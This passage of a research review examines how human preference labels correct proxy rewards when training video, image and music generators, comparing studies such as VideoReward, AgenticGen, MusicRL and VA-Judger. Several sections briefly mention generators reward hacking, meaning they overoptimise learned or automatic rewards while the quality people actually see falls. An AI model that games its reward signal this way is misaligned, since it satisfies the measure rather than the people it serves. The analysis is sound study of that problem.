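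Zhai, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Human Sense*, try to deal with disagreement by filtering labels and predicting a distribution of scores. They use data from Video-Bench, where four people rated each generated video on several qualities. They trust a video's ratings if all four agree, or if three agree and the fourth is at most one point away. They train a scoring model on the trusted videos and use its predictions to replace the ratings of the others. The agreement test failed 28.8% of the videos on how well they show the requested action and 42.9% on motion quality.

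The reward model then predicts a probability distribution over scores. Part of its loss is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one must move probability to turn one distribution into another. But the target distribution puts all its probability on a single label $y$. In its simplest form, the distance is then just the average error of the predicted scores $z$:

$$W_1(p_\theta, \delta_y) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_\theta}\,\lVert z - y \rVert.$$

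This is smallest when the prediction has no spread. Suppose the four ratings of the smooth chase are 5, 5, 2 and 2. The video fails the agreement test, and the scoring model might replace the four ratings with 3.6. The reward model is then trained towards predicting 3.6 with certainty, although no rater gave that score. A target with half its probability on 5 and half on 2 would have kept the raters' disagreement.

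With ties excluded, filtering raised the reward model's accuracy from 80.3% to 83.3% on action and from 86.4% to 87.9% on motion. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 66 untied pairs, so the gains would be two pairs on action and one on motion. With ties included, the gain on motion was larger, from 65.7% to 71.7%. Generators trained with the filtered reward also scored slightly higher on automatic measures, but no people evaluated them. The study used stored human ratings that a model had partly replaced, which is almost the reverse of correcting a proxy with human labels.

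Some disagreement is noise. A tired rater may not notice the melting arm, and Lian and colleagues found that people agreed less on comparisons between videos than on simple pass-or-fail labels. But agreement on a single video can't distinguish a careless rater from one with a different taste. Suppose a fifth of viewers strongly dislike slow chases and rate them three points lower than everyone else does. With four raters per video, all four belong to the majority only 41% of the time, so more than half of the slow chases fail the test. The ones that pass almost never include a minority opinion, so an 80% majority looks almost unanimous in the labels that train the scoring model. The model learns the majority's taste from these labels and applies it to the rest of the videos.

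A team can check whether disagreement between raters comes from noise or taste by showing some clips to the same people again. If a rater's answers change, much of the disagreement is noise. If the same people keep preferring faster clips, the disagreement reflects taste, and filtering would remove it. This check requires a record of who gave each label, which is easy to keep during collection but impossible to reconstruct later.

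### Who should supply the labels

Whether a team may discard a minority's labels depends on why it asked people for labels. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to label. They can provide evidence about facts or a community's preferences. Or they can have authority, so that their decision binds the designers even when the designers disagree. Coyne writes about language models, but the roles apply equally well to video.

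| Role | Who should supply labels | How to check them | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers would | Against the designers' own labels | Majority choice |
| Evidence about a fact | People able to judge that fact | By agreement between raters | Majority choice |
| Evidence about a community's preferences | A representative sample | Not by agreement | Share of votes |
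| Authority | A random, representative group | Not by agreement | By a rule that is fair to those who lose |

If raters are meant to apply the designers' judgement and the designers want fast chases, the viewer who picked the smooth clip made a mistake, and the team can overrule that choice. Sparse labels suit this role well because the designers could label 200 pairs themselves in under two hours, at half a minute each, without recruiting anyone.

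Whether the motorbike's wheel bends is a question of fact, so any attentive person can supply evidence and the team can discard outliers. If the team wants to know what viewers in general prefer, discarding outliers distorts the answer. The number of labels also matters more for preferences. If the team shows each of 200 pairs to a different randomly chosen person, it can estimate the average preference to within 7 points, but it learns almost nothing about how divided people are on any particular pair. If it shows 10 pairs to 20 people each, it can estimate how divided they are on each pair, but only to within 22 points, and it covers very few clips.

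The most demanding role for human raters is to have authority over what a system should do. Coyne argues that a lone rater lacks this authority, but that a randomly chosen, representative group might have it, provided the designers agree to accept its decisions. Users who answer questions in an app during training are easy to reach, but they aren't such a group because they choose to take part.

Coyne argues that designers should settle most questions of style, because these questions have no objective answer and companies have a legitimate interest in how their products behave. On that view, a team may decide that its generator should favour fast, energetic clips. The team should then describe the result as its own choice. Coyne warns that developers can appear to hand responsibility to raters while keeping control of the outcome. A team that reweights people's choices and still calls the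 result "human preference" would risk doing this.

The user who wrote the prompt doesn't quite fit any of the three roles. That user doesn't represent a population, but is the best source of evidence about what the prompt meant. A few labels from prompt writers may therefore be more useful than many from strangers for judging whether a response follows instructions.

Coyne recommends splitting the labelling task into separate questions and choosing raters for each. For the chase, the team could ask prompt writers about speed, any careful viewer about melting arms, and its own designers about style. This is harder with sparse labels. If the team divides 200 labels evenly among four yes-or-no questions, the percentage of yes answers to each has a margin of error of about 14 points.

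### What people say they want and what they reward

Asking raters for their priorities could be an easier way to interpret their choices, if the two correspond closely. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested this for ratings of text in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*. They used PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people stated how much seven qualities, including factual accuracy, safety and creativity, mattered to them. The participants then wrote their own prompts and rated answers to each from up to four models, for a total of 29,347 answers.

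Ratings depended heavily on factors the survey had not covered. Among answers to the same prompt, those one standard deviation longer were rated 5.6 points higher on average, on a 100-point scale. Similarity to the prompt, a rough measure of relevance, was associated with ratings 3.7 points higher. Refusals and disclaimers lowered ratings by 2.1 points, and cautionary words, used as a proxy for safety, made no difference.

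People who said a quality mattered more to them did not reliably give higher ratings to answers that scored well on an automatic text measure of it (the average effect was 0.09 points, with a standard error of 0.08). They did, however, rate models that other participants considered strong on that quality 0.93 points higher. This suggests that their ratings did reflect their stated priorities, but the text measures were poor substitutes for what they meant. The measure of factual accuracy, for example, counted numbers and capitalised words. A gap between what people say and what they choose can therefore come from poor measurement as well as from the people themselves.

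Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations rewarded length less in later ones, but their relative priorities among the seven qualities did not predict how much they rewarded length. The reasons participants gave for a choice mostly matched their impressions of the chosen answer and had little to do with its measured features. Even so, the most useful personal information raised the accuracy of predicting a person's choices by only 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points for a better model of everyone's choices together.

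The results are correlations from short conversations with models that are now almost three years old. Chen and colleagues did not study video, where smoothness could influence preferences as length does in text. If it does, a viewer could sincerely say that following the prompt matters most and still choose the slow chase. Asking "Should the vehicles move faster?" might then reveal more than asking how much the viewer cares about realism or accuracy, and would take no more effort.

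## Evidence from video, images and audio

Much of the evidence for correcting proxies with human labels comes from robots, games and text. To test whether this works for media generators, researchers have to train several versions of the same generator on different labels and have people judge the results.

### What a decisive test needs

Suppose the team in the running example wants to know whether 200 human labels can correct 10,000 labels from a model judge. It would train the same generator four times, changing only the labels each time.

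| Version | Judge labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy only | 10,000 | 0 |
| Human only | 0 | 200, collected before training |
| Both, stored | 10,000 | 200, collected before training |
| Both, live | 10,000 | 200, in four batches during training |

If a version trained on both kinds of label beats the proxy-only version, the human labels helped. If it doesn't also beat the human-only version, the judge's labels added nothing. The last two versions differ only in when people gave their labels, so any difference in their results is due to timing.

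The human-only version should have the same 200 human labels if the goal is to measure what the judge adds, and the same total budget if the goal is to find out whether the judge saves money. If a judge label costs 1 cent and a human label costs 50 cents, the 10,000 judge labels cost as much as 200 human ones, so a human-only version with the same total budget should get 400 human labels.

The final comparison needs raters who supplied no training labels and don't know which version made which clip. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%, the team needs about 780 independent comparisons. With 200, it could reliably detect only a win rate of about 60% or higher. Repeating each training run would show how much of the difference between versions comes from chance variation between runs.

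None of the studies below meets all of these conditions. Some train the right versions but use a reward model to choose the best one, while others use human judges but omit an important version.

### Video reward models trained on large human datasets

The best-known video reward models use far more human labels than a sparse correction would. Liu and colleagues trained VideoReward on their dataset of 182,000 labelled pairs from twelve generators. VideoReward gives separate scores for visual quality, motion quality and how well the video matches the prompt. The first two scores shouldn't depend on the prompt, so the network computes them before it processes the prompt.

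Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *VisionReward*, broke preferences about video into 64 yes-or-no questions. Annotators gave about 2 million answers on 33,000 videos, and a vision-language model learned to answer the same questions. The reward is a weighted sum,

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{64} w_i a_i,$$

where $a_i$ is 1 if the answer to question $i$ is yes and 0 otherwise. Xu and colleagues fitted the weights to only 1,795 human comparisons, or about 28 per weight. A team could refit these weights to new preferences with fairly few labels, for example to stop the reward from penalising movement. But refitting can't help if the model answers the questions wrongly, and teaching it to answer them took millions of human judgements.

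The table gives the share of human choices that each reward model predicted correctly, excluding ties. VideoScore is an earlier reward model that also learned from human annotations.

| Reward model | GenAI-Bench | VideoGen-RewardBench | MonetBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoScore | 71.7% | 50.2% | 54.9% |
| VisionReward | 72.4% | 67.6% | 72.1% |
| VideoReward | 72.9% | 73.6% | – |

The results in the first two columns come from Liu and colleagues, and those in the third from Xu and colleagues. GenAI-Bench consists of two-second clips from old generators, and all three models do about equally well on it. In Xu and colleagues' own test on GenAI-Bench, PickScore beat VisionReward by a point, even though it was designed for single images. On the longer clips in the other two benchmarks, VideoScore's accuracy is close to chance, as one would expect if its human labels had become outdated.

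The two newer models' lead is harder to interpret because Liu and colleagues built VideoGen-RewardBench, and Xu and colleagues built MonetBench using the same three generators that made VisionReward's training clips.

### What these reward models do to a generator

Liu and colleagues used VideoReward to relabel the preference pairs, then trained a video generator with Flow-DPO on the new labels rather than directly on the human ones. The new labels are proxy labels based on older human labels.

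They tried two settings for the KL penalty. A direct derivation from diffusion models gives a strength of

$$\beta_t = \beta(1-t)^2,$$

where $t$ is the noise level, from 0 for a clean video to 1 for pure noise. At $t = 0.9$, the penalty has only 1% of its full strength, so the generator can drift most freely at the noisiest steps. The alternative is to keep $\beta$ constant.

The first three columns give the share of prompts on which VideoReward scored the trained generator above the original. VBench is a separate automatic benchmark.

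| Training | Visual quality | Motion quality | Text match | VBench total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 83.2 |
| Winners only | 61.3% | 76.1% | 46.4% | 82.3 |
| Flow-DPO, changing penalty | 88.4% | 91.2% | 28.1% | 80.9 |
| Flow-DPO, constant penalty | 91.0% | 81.0% | 68.3% | 83.4 |

With the changing penalty, the generator scored higher on visual quality and motion but much lower on matching its prompts. A single overall score could have hidden that drop. The constant penalty improved all three qualities according to VideoReward, but the VBench total rose by only 0.2 points. VideoReward supplied both the training labels and the scores in the first three columns, so its errors can't be detected from those columns.

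People also compared the constant-penalty version with the original generator, and Liu and colleagues report that the results supported the automatic ones. They did not include the obvious comparison with a version trained directly on the human labels they already had. Without it, we can't tell whether the reward model improved on the labels or lost information from them.

Liu and colleagues also warn that too much Flow-DPO training badly damaged the videos, and that VideoReward's scores can stay high while people see a marked fall in quality. They attribute the second problem to the reward being differentiable, which lets a generator follow its gradient towards higher scores. Differentiability can't explain hacking under DPO, which uses the reward model only to choose between finished clips.

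Xu and colleagues trained the generator CogVideoX-2B once on choices made by VisionReward and once on choices made by VideoScore. Five annotators compared the results, and the VisionReward version had a 31.6% higher win rate. Both reward models learned from stored human annotations, so the experiment compares two human datasets and the models built on them, not human labels with proxy labels.

Their method keeps a pair for training only if the winner scores at least as well as the loser on every group of questions. On the larger CogVideoX-5B, this rule increased the gain in VisionReward's total score from 0.21 to 0.27. It also limited the loss of movement that Wu and colleagues describe in *DenseDPO*. The movement score fell from 0.053 to 0.034 with ordinary selection, but only to 0.042 with the rule.

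A recent result weakens the case for relying on large stored datasets. *IsoVRBench* (2026) trained three versions of a newer generator, Wan2.2-TI2V-5B, one with VideoReward and the others with two reward models that learned from what it calls interventions. One of these two reward models was trained without human preference labels. In a human study, the generator trained with it won 266 of 480 comparisons (55.4%), while the VideoReward version won 208 (43.3%). If the comparisons were independent, a gap this large is very unlikely to be chance. The third version won 246, which is not clearly fewer than 266.

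This test has proxy-only and human-based versions, and people judged the outcome. It doesn't show that human labels are unnecessary, because VideoReward's labels cover generators from 2023 and 2024 and may be out of date for Wan2.2. Fresh labels might have done better.

### Separate reward models in Seedance 1.0

ByteDance trained Seedance 1.0, its 2025 video generator, with three reward models that each score a different aspect of human preference. The first scores whether a clip matches its prompt and whether its contents hold their shape. The second rewards larger, livelier movement and penalises artefacts. Rewarding movement offsets the advantage that slow clips get from looking cleaner. The third scores beauty from keyframes alone. Training maximises a combination of the three scores.

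Annotators labelled clips by picking the best and worst on one quality at a time, provided the best clip was no worse on the others. The developers then alternated between training the generator and updating the reward models over several rounds, which they found more stable than updating the reward models continuously. Their published curves show all the rewards rising, but training maximises those rewards, so the curves are weak evidence of what viewers think. Seedance shows how a company refreshes its reward models, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the human labels.

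### Learning from adverts on TikTok

ByteDance has also trained a system on how people respond to its videos. *AgenticGen* (Bu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes TikTok adverts from a seller's product details and existing footage. A vision-language model first chooses from more than a dozen strategies, such as changing the music, generating new shots or remixing old clips. It then writes a detailed plan, which Seedance 2.0 and editing tools turn into a video. Only the vision-language model is trained on the feedback, while the video generator stays fixed.

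Ordinary click data would be a poor guide to which advert is better, because advertising systems show some videos more often than others and to different people. A high click-through rate may therefore reflect the audience. Bu and colleagues reserved some of TikTok's traffic for what they call impression-balanced delivery. For each product, they made 12 videos, bypassed the usual selection and ranking, and showed viewers one of the 12 at random. They used a video's click-through rate only after the video had been shown at least 1,000 times. They then paired the videos with the highest and lowest rates for training.

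Random display removes most of the bias but not the noise. Suppose all 12 videos are equally good and 2% of viewers click. After 1,000 impressions each, chance alone would put the highest rate at about 2.7% and the lowest at about 1.3%. Those two videos would still enter the training data as a winner and a loser.

Bu and colleagues collected a million pairs in a month and used them to train a performance reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss. If each pair came from its own group of 12 videos, the data required at least 12 billion impressions. Like other click data, these pairs are not human labels.

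The model compared videos for the same product and predicted the winner in 60.9% of held-out pairs. A version that classified each video separately as good or bad managed 52.9%. With video features alone, accuracy was 56.6%, and adding the soundtrack raised it to 58.4%. Adding descriptions of the story and advertising features such as slogans raised it to 60.9%. Bu and colleagues attribute the modest accuracy partly to the model's lack of information about individual viewers. Noise in the click labels probably contributes as well.

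An advert can attract clicks with a misleading hook, or despite visible glitches. Bu and colleagues therefore trained a second reward model, the rubric reward model, on human judgements of quality. TikTok's advertising experts wrote the standards, and three annotators labelled each pair. Bu and colleagues kept the 10,000 pairs on which all three agreed.

Training raised this model's agreement with people from 55.4% to 69.5% on held-out pairs, which were all relatively clear cases because of the unanimity rule. On the click-based pairs, it picked the winner only 53.3% of the time. Click noise can't fully explain this low accuracy, because the performance model reached 60.9% on the same pairs. Meeting these quality standards seems to have little to do with attracting clicks.

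Bu and colleagues had one human-labelled pair for every 100 click-labelled pairs. They trained a separate reward on the human labels and combined it with the click reward, with weights of 0.4 and 0.6, rather than using the human labels to estimate where clicks go wrong.

**Training the planner.** Bu and colleagues first trained the planning model on 50,000 click-based pairs for each of its two stages. To collect pairs for one stage, they held the other fixed, so that differences in clicks came mainly from one decision. They used DPO with an extra term that raises the probability of each pair's winner, to keep the plans correctly formatted. Han and colleagues used a similar term against manifold drift.

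The planner then made new plans and learned from their scores. The reward for choosing strategies combined each strategy's average performance across products with how closely the choice matched the best-performing set for that product. To score the detailed plan, the two reward models scored the finished video.

Bu and colleagues trained three versions of the planner to see what each reward contributed to the detailed plans. The table shows each version's win rate against the planner as it was before any preference training, as scored by each reward model.

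| Final training stage | Performance model | Rubric model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 54.2% | 49.5% |
| Click reward only | 61.0% | 51.7% |
| Human-quality reward only | 50.8% | 60.2% |
| Both | 60.5% | 55.9% |

Training on both rewards kept about 95% of the possible gain on clicks and 57% of the gain on quality. The comparison includes the proxy-only, human-only and combined versions that a decisive test requires. However, the reward models used to train the planners also scored them, so the results mostly show that each planner learned to increase the reward it was trained on.

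The live test on TikTok measured real user behavior but compared only two versions of the planner, the fully trained one and the one before preference training. With the fully trained planner, the click-through rate was 2.72% higher and the conversion rate, the share of clicks that led to an action such as a purchase, was 2.63% higher. These are relative changes, so a 2% click-through rate would become about 2.05%.

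Advertiser value, which is the number of conversions multiplied by the advertiser's bid for each, rose by 9.61%. More clicks and conversions alone would have raised it by only 5.4%, so the rest must come from a shift towards conversions with higher bids. Bu and colleagues suggest that high bidders supply better footage, which gives the planner more usable material.

The reported lifts have no confidence intervals, but detecting a 2.72% lift in a 2% click-through rate takes only about a million impressions per version, which TikTok could easily supply. The gain in clicks is therefore plausible, but the test can't show whether the human-quality reward contributed to it, because no live version used the click reward alone.

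AgenticGen's live outcome measures sales. Nobody asked viewers whether they liked the advert or whether the product matched it. A conversion is stronger evidence of interest than a click, but a buyer can still be disappointed. A team that wants clips to match users' prompts would have to treat sales as a proxy.

Training also used stored feedback. The deployed planner made the videos, viewers responded to them, and the next version learned from the accumulated results. Bu and colleagues explain that the planner can't learn directly from live responses because each video has to run too long before its click-through rate stabilizes.

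### Learning from example images

People can also express a preference by choosing examples of what they want. *Fake it till You Make it* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) presents GAN-RM, a reward model that learns from about 500 examples and no comparisons. Users are meant to supply the examples, but in the main image experiment the researchers selected them from JourneyDB, a public image dataset.

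GAN-RM trains a small network, on top of pretrained image features, to distinguish the examples from the generator's own images. The reward is the network's confidence that an image belongs with the examples. With equal numbers of each, a perfect network would give an image $x$ odds of

$$\frac{p_{\text{examples}}(x)}{p_{\text{generator}}(x)}.$$

Suppose 60% of the examples have strong colours, compared with 20% of the generator's images. The odds are then 3 to 1 for an image with strong colours and 1 to 2 for one without, so the generator learns to use strong colours more often. Once 60% of its images have them, a retrained network would no longer reward strong colours, but a network that was never retrained would push the generator past 60%.

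GAN-RM therefore retrains its network on the generator's latest images in every round. This keeps the reward current without new human labels, although the examples never change. The network also rewards any feature that separates the examples from the generated images, whether or not people care about that feature. RealDPO has the same risk with real videos. GAN-RM's network doesn't take the prompt as input, so it can't directly reward an image for matching the prompt.

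After each round of retraining, the generator trained with DPO on the images the network scored highest and lowest for each prompt. The table compares the final PickScores with those from DPO training on a million stored human labels.

| Generator | Before training | GAN-RM, 500 examples | DPO, 1 million human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 19.46 | 20.03 | 19.87 |
| SDXL | 21.24 | 21.31 | 21.63 |

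On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the older generator, GAN-RM got a better PickScore than DPO, even though PickScore learned from the same human labels as the DPO version. On SDXL, GAN-RM's gain was less than a fifth of DPO's. When 14 people compared Stable Diffusion 1.5 images for 50 prompts, they preferred the GAN-RM version to the original 74.4% of the time. Nobody compared GAN-RM with DPO using human labels, so the claim that 500 examples can rival a million labels rests on automatic scores.

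### Music from automatic rewards and user preferences

An audio experiment, *MusicRL* (Cideron, Girgin and colleagues, 2024), comes closest to the standard. It trained three versions of MusicLM, a Google model that generates music from text.

The first version used two automatic rewards. One measured how similar the music was to the prompt. The other was trained on human ratings to predict how people would rate the sound quality, so this version still relied partly on human judgement.

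Cideron and colleagues trained the second version using the preferences of people who used MusicLM in a web app. The app made two 20-second clips for each prompt, and the user could award a trophy to one of them. Users received no instructions about what to judge. The researchers kept only choices by users who had listened to both clips, which left 300,000 pairs. They trained the third version on the automatic rewards and then on the users' preferences.

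Experienced listeners rated clips for 101 prompts, with three ratings per comparison. The table gives win rates without ties.

| Version | Against the original | Against automatic only | Against users only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic rewards only | 83% | – | about even |
| User preferences only | 74% | about even | – |
| Both | 87% | 66% | 62% |

The combined version beat both others, so each kind of reward seems to have helped. The automatic rewards were poor substitutes for users' choices. Users chose the clip with the better text match only 51.6% of the time, and the one with the better predicted sound quality 53.3% of the time.

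The reward model trained on users' choices predicted the user's choice in only 60% of new pairs. Members of Cideron's team did no better when they judged 156 of the pairs, so much of the error probably comes from differences in taste. A reward model can still learn what users like on average from many inconsistent choices.

The user-preference score can also overstate the improvement. It rose from about −1.5 to more than 1.5 during training. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 3 would mean that the new version wins 95% of comparisons with the original, but listeners preferred the selected version only 74% of the time. Reward hacking may not explain the whole difference, because the listeners were not the app's users and the selected version came from partway through training.

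Training on all the rewards together did worse than training on the automatic rewards first and adding the user reward afterwards. Cideron and colleagues suggest that the generator begins to overoptimise the user reward within 2,000 steps, while the automatic rewards take about 10,000 steps to optimise. A correction learned from human labels may therefore be most useful when it is applied late in training and only briefly.

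MusicRL used 300,000 stored preference pairs from a different version of MusicLM, so it did not test sparse or live labels. In late 2025, the review *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences* (2025) still called this the largest known set of human preferences for generated music. The combined version's lead may be partly due to its having had more training than the other two.

In early tests, a reward model trained from scratch on the users' choices did no better than guessing, which is discouraging for small datasets. Cideron and colleagues therefore started from MusicLM's weights.

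### Video with sound

When a generator makes video and sound together, each part can be good while the combination makes no sense. *VA-Judger* (Huang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well existing metrics match people's preferences for such clips. On 1,150 pairs, seven metrics agreed with people between 50% and 57% of the time, and the best way of combining them reached 59%.

VideoReward, one of the seven, agreed with people 48% of the time on clips from commercial generators such as Veo 3.1 and Sora 2. Its age may be one reason for the low agreement, as with VideoScore, but it also can't process the sound that people were judging.

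Huang and colleagues divided the labelling between a model judge and people according to difficulty. In trials with 200 pairs each, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on 80% of easy pairs, where one generator was clearly better, but only 60% of hard pairs, where both clips came from the same generator. They used Gemini to label 4,390 easy pairs and had people label all 9,146 hard ones. The annotators also marked which qualities decided each choice, such as sound quality or fit with the prompt.

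This is a sensible use of human effort because the human labels go where the proxy is weakest. But people labelled about two thirds of the pairs, and they finished before the generator's training began, so their labels were neither sparse nor live.

The resulting reward model, VA-Judger, was first trained on Gemini's written comparisons of the easy pairs. For the hard pairs, Huang and colleagues kept only the 4,436 written comparisons that matched both the human choice and the qualities the annotator had marked. In the last stage, half of the model's reward came from choosing the right clip and half from scoring that clip higher on the marked qualities. Its choices matched people's on 76% of easy pairs, 66% of hard pairs and 63% of pairs from the commercial generators.

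The researchers then used VA-Judger to train LTX-2, an open generator of video with sound. They compared the resulting model with OmniNFT, which trains LTX-2 in the same framework but takes its reward from automatic metrics. Twenty adults chose the best of three clips for each of 200 prompts.

| Reward used to train LTX-2 | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| None | 10.1% |
| Automatic metrics (OmniNFT) | 27.6% |
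| VA-Judger | 62.3% |

The gap is far too large to be chance, and this is the strongest direct evidence for a reward based on human labels. But the two rewards differ in more than their labels, because VA-Judger judges picture, sound and prompt together. Huang and colleagues also trained LTX-2 using the model VA-Judger started from, before its preference training, as the reward. That version of LTX-2 did worse on most automatic metrics, but they left it out of the human test. They did not train a judge on Gemini's labels for the hard pairs, which would have shown what the 9,146 human labels added.

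One automatic result doesn't fit the overall improvement. DeSync, which measures how far sound and picture are out of step, fell from 0.43 to 0.23 with OmniNFT but rose to 0.59 with VA-Judger. Huang and colleagues point out that OmniNFT trained on this metric, so its low value may reflect reward hacking, but that doesn't explain why VA-Judger scored worse than the original generator. Synchronisation may have suffered without bothering viewers much, or the metric may be unreliable. In Huang and colleagues' benchmark, choosing the clip that an automatic measure rated as better synchronised matched people's choice only 53% of the time.

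### The studies side by side

None of these video, image or audio studies corrects a proxy reward with sparse human labels collected during training, so they don't show whether doing so works. MusicRL has the best set of model versions to compare and includes a human evaluation, but it used a very large number of labels collected beforehand.

| Study | Proxy | Human labels | Timing | Versions compared | Outcome measure | Result |
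|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Flow-DPO | VideoReward's choices | 182,000 pairs, used to train VideoReward | Stored | Original, winners only, Flow-DPO | VideoReward; people for Flow-DPO against the original | 91% win rate on visual quality, according to VideoReward |
| Xu and colleagues, VisionReward | VisionReward's or VideoScore's choices | About 2 million answers and 1,795 pairs | Stored | Original, VideoScore, VisionReward | Five annotators | 31.6% higher win rate than with VideoScore |
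| *IsoVRBench* | Reward models trained on interventions | None for the best version | Stored | Two intervention-trained rewards, VideoReward | People | 55.4% of comparisons won, against 43.3% for VideoReward |
| Seedance 1.0 | Three reward models based on human labels | – | Between rounds | Several training methods | Its own reward models | All rewards rose |
| Bu and colleagues, AgenticGen | Clicks on a million pairs | 10,000 unanimous pairs | Stored, from a deployed system | Offline: clicks, human quality, both. Live: before and after | Offline: its own reward models. Live: clicks and sales | Clicks up 2.72%, advertiser value up 9.61% |
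| Liu and colleagues, GAN-RM | Resemblance to example images | 500 chosen images, no comparisons | Stored | Original, GAN-RM, DPO on a million labels | Automatic scores; people against the original only | 74.4% win rate against the original |
| Pham and colleagues, DeDPO | Qwen2.5-VL's choices | 1,250 pairs | Stored | Human only, mixed, corrected, all human | PickScore and a model judge | PickScore 21.91, against 21.76 for human only (SD1.5, FiFA-5K) |
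| *HERO* | None | 512 judgements per task on four tasks, 1,152 on a fifth | Live | Original, rewritten prompt, DreamBooth, *HERO* | People, including those who gave the training labels | Success on four tasks rose from 35–42% to 75–100% |
| Cideron and colleagues, MusicRL | Text match and predicted sound quality | 300,000 pairs, plus quality ratings | Stored | Original, automatic, users, both | Experienced listeners | Both beat automatic only (66%) and users only (62%) |
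| Huang and colleagues, VA-Judger | Gemini's labels on 4,390 easy pairs | 9,146 hard pairs | Stored | Original, automatic metrics, VA-Judger | Twenty adults | 62.3% of choices, against 27.6% for automatic metrics |
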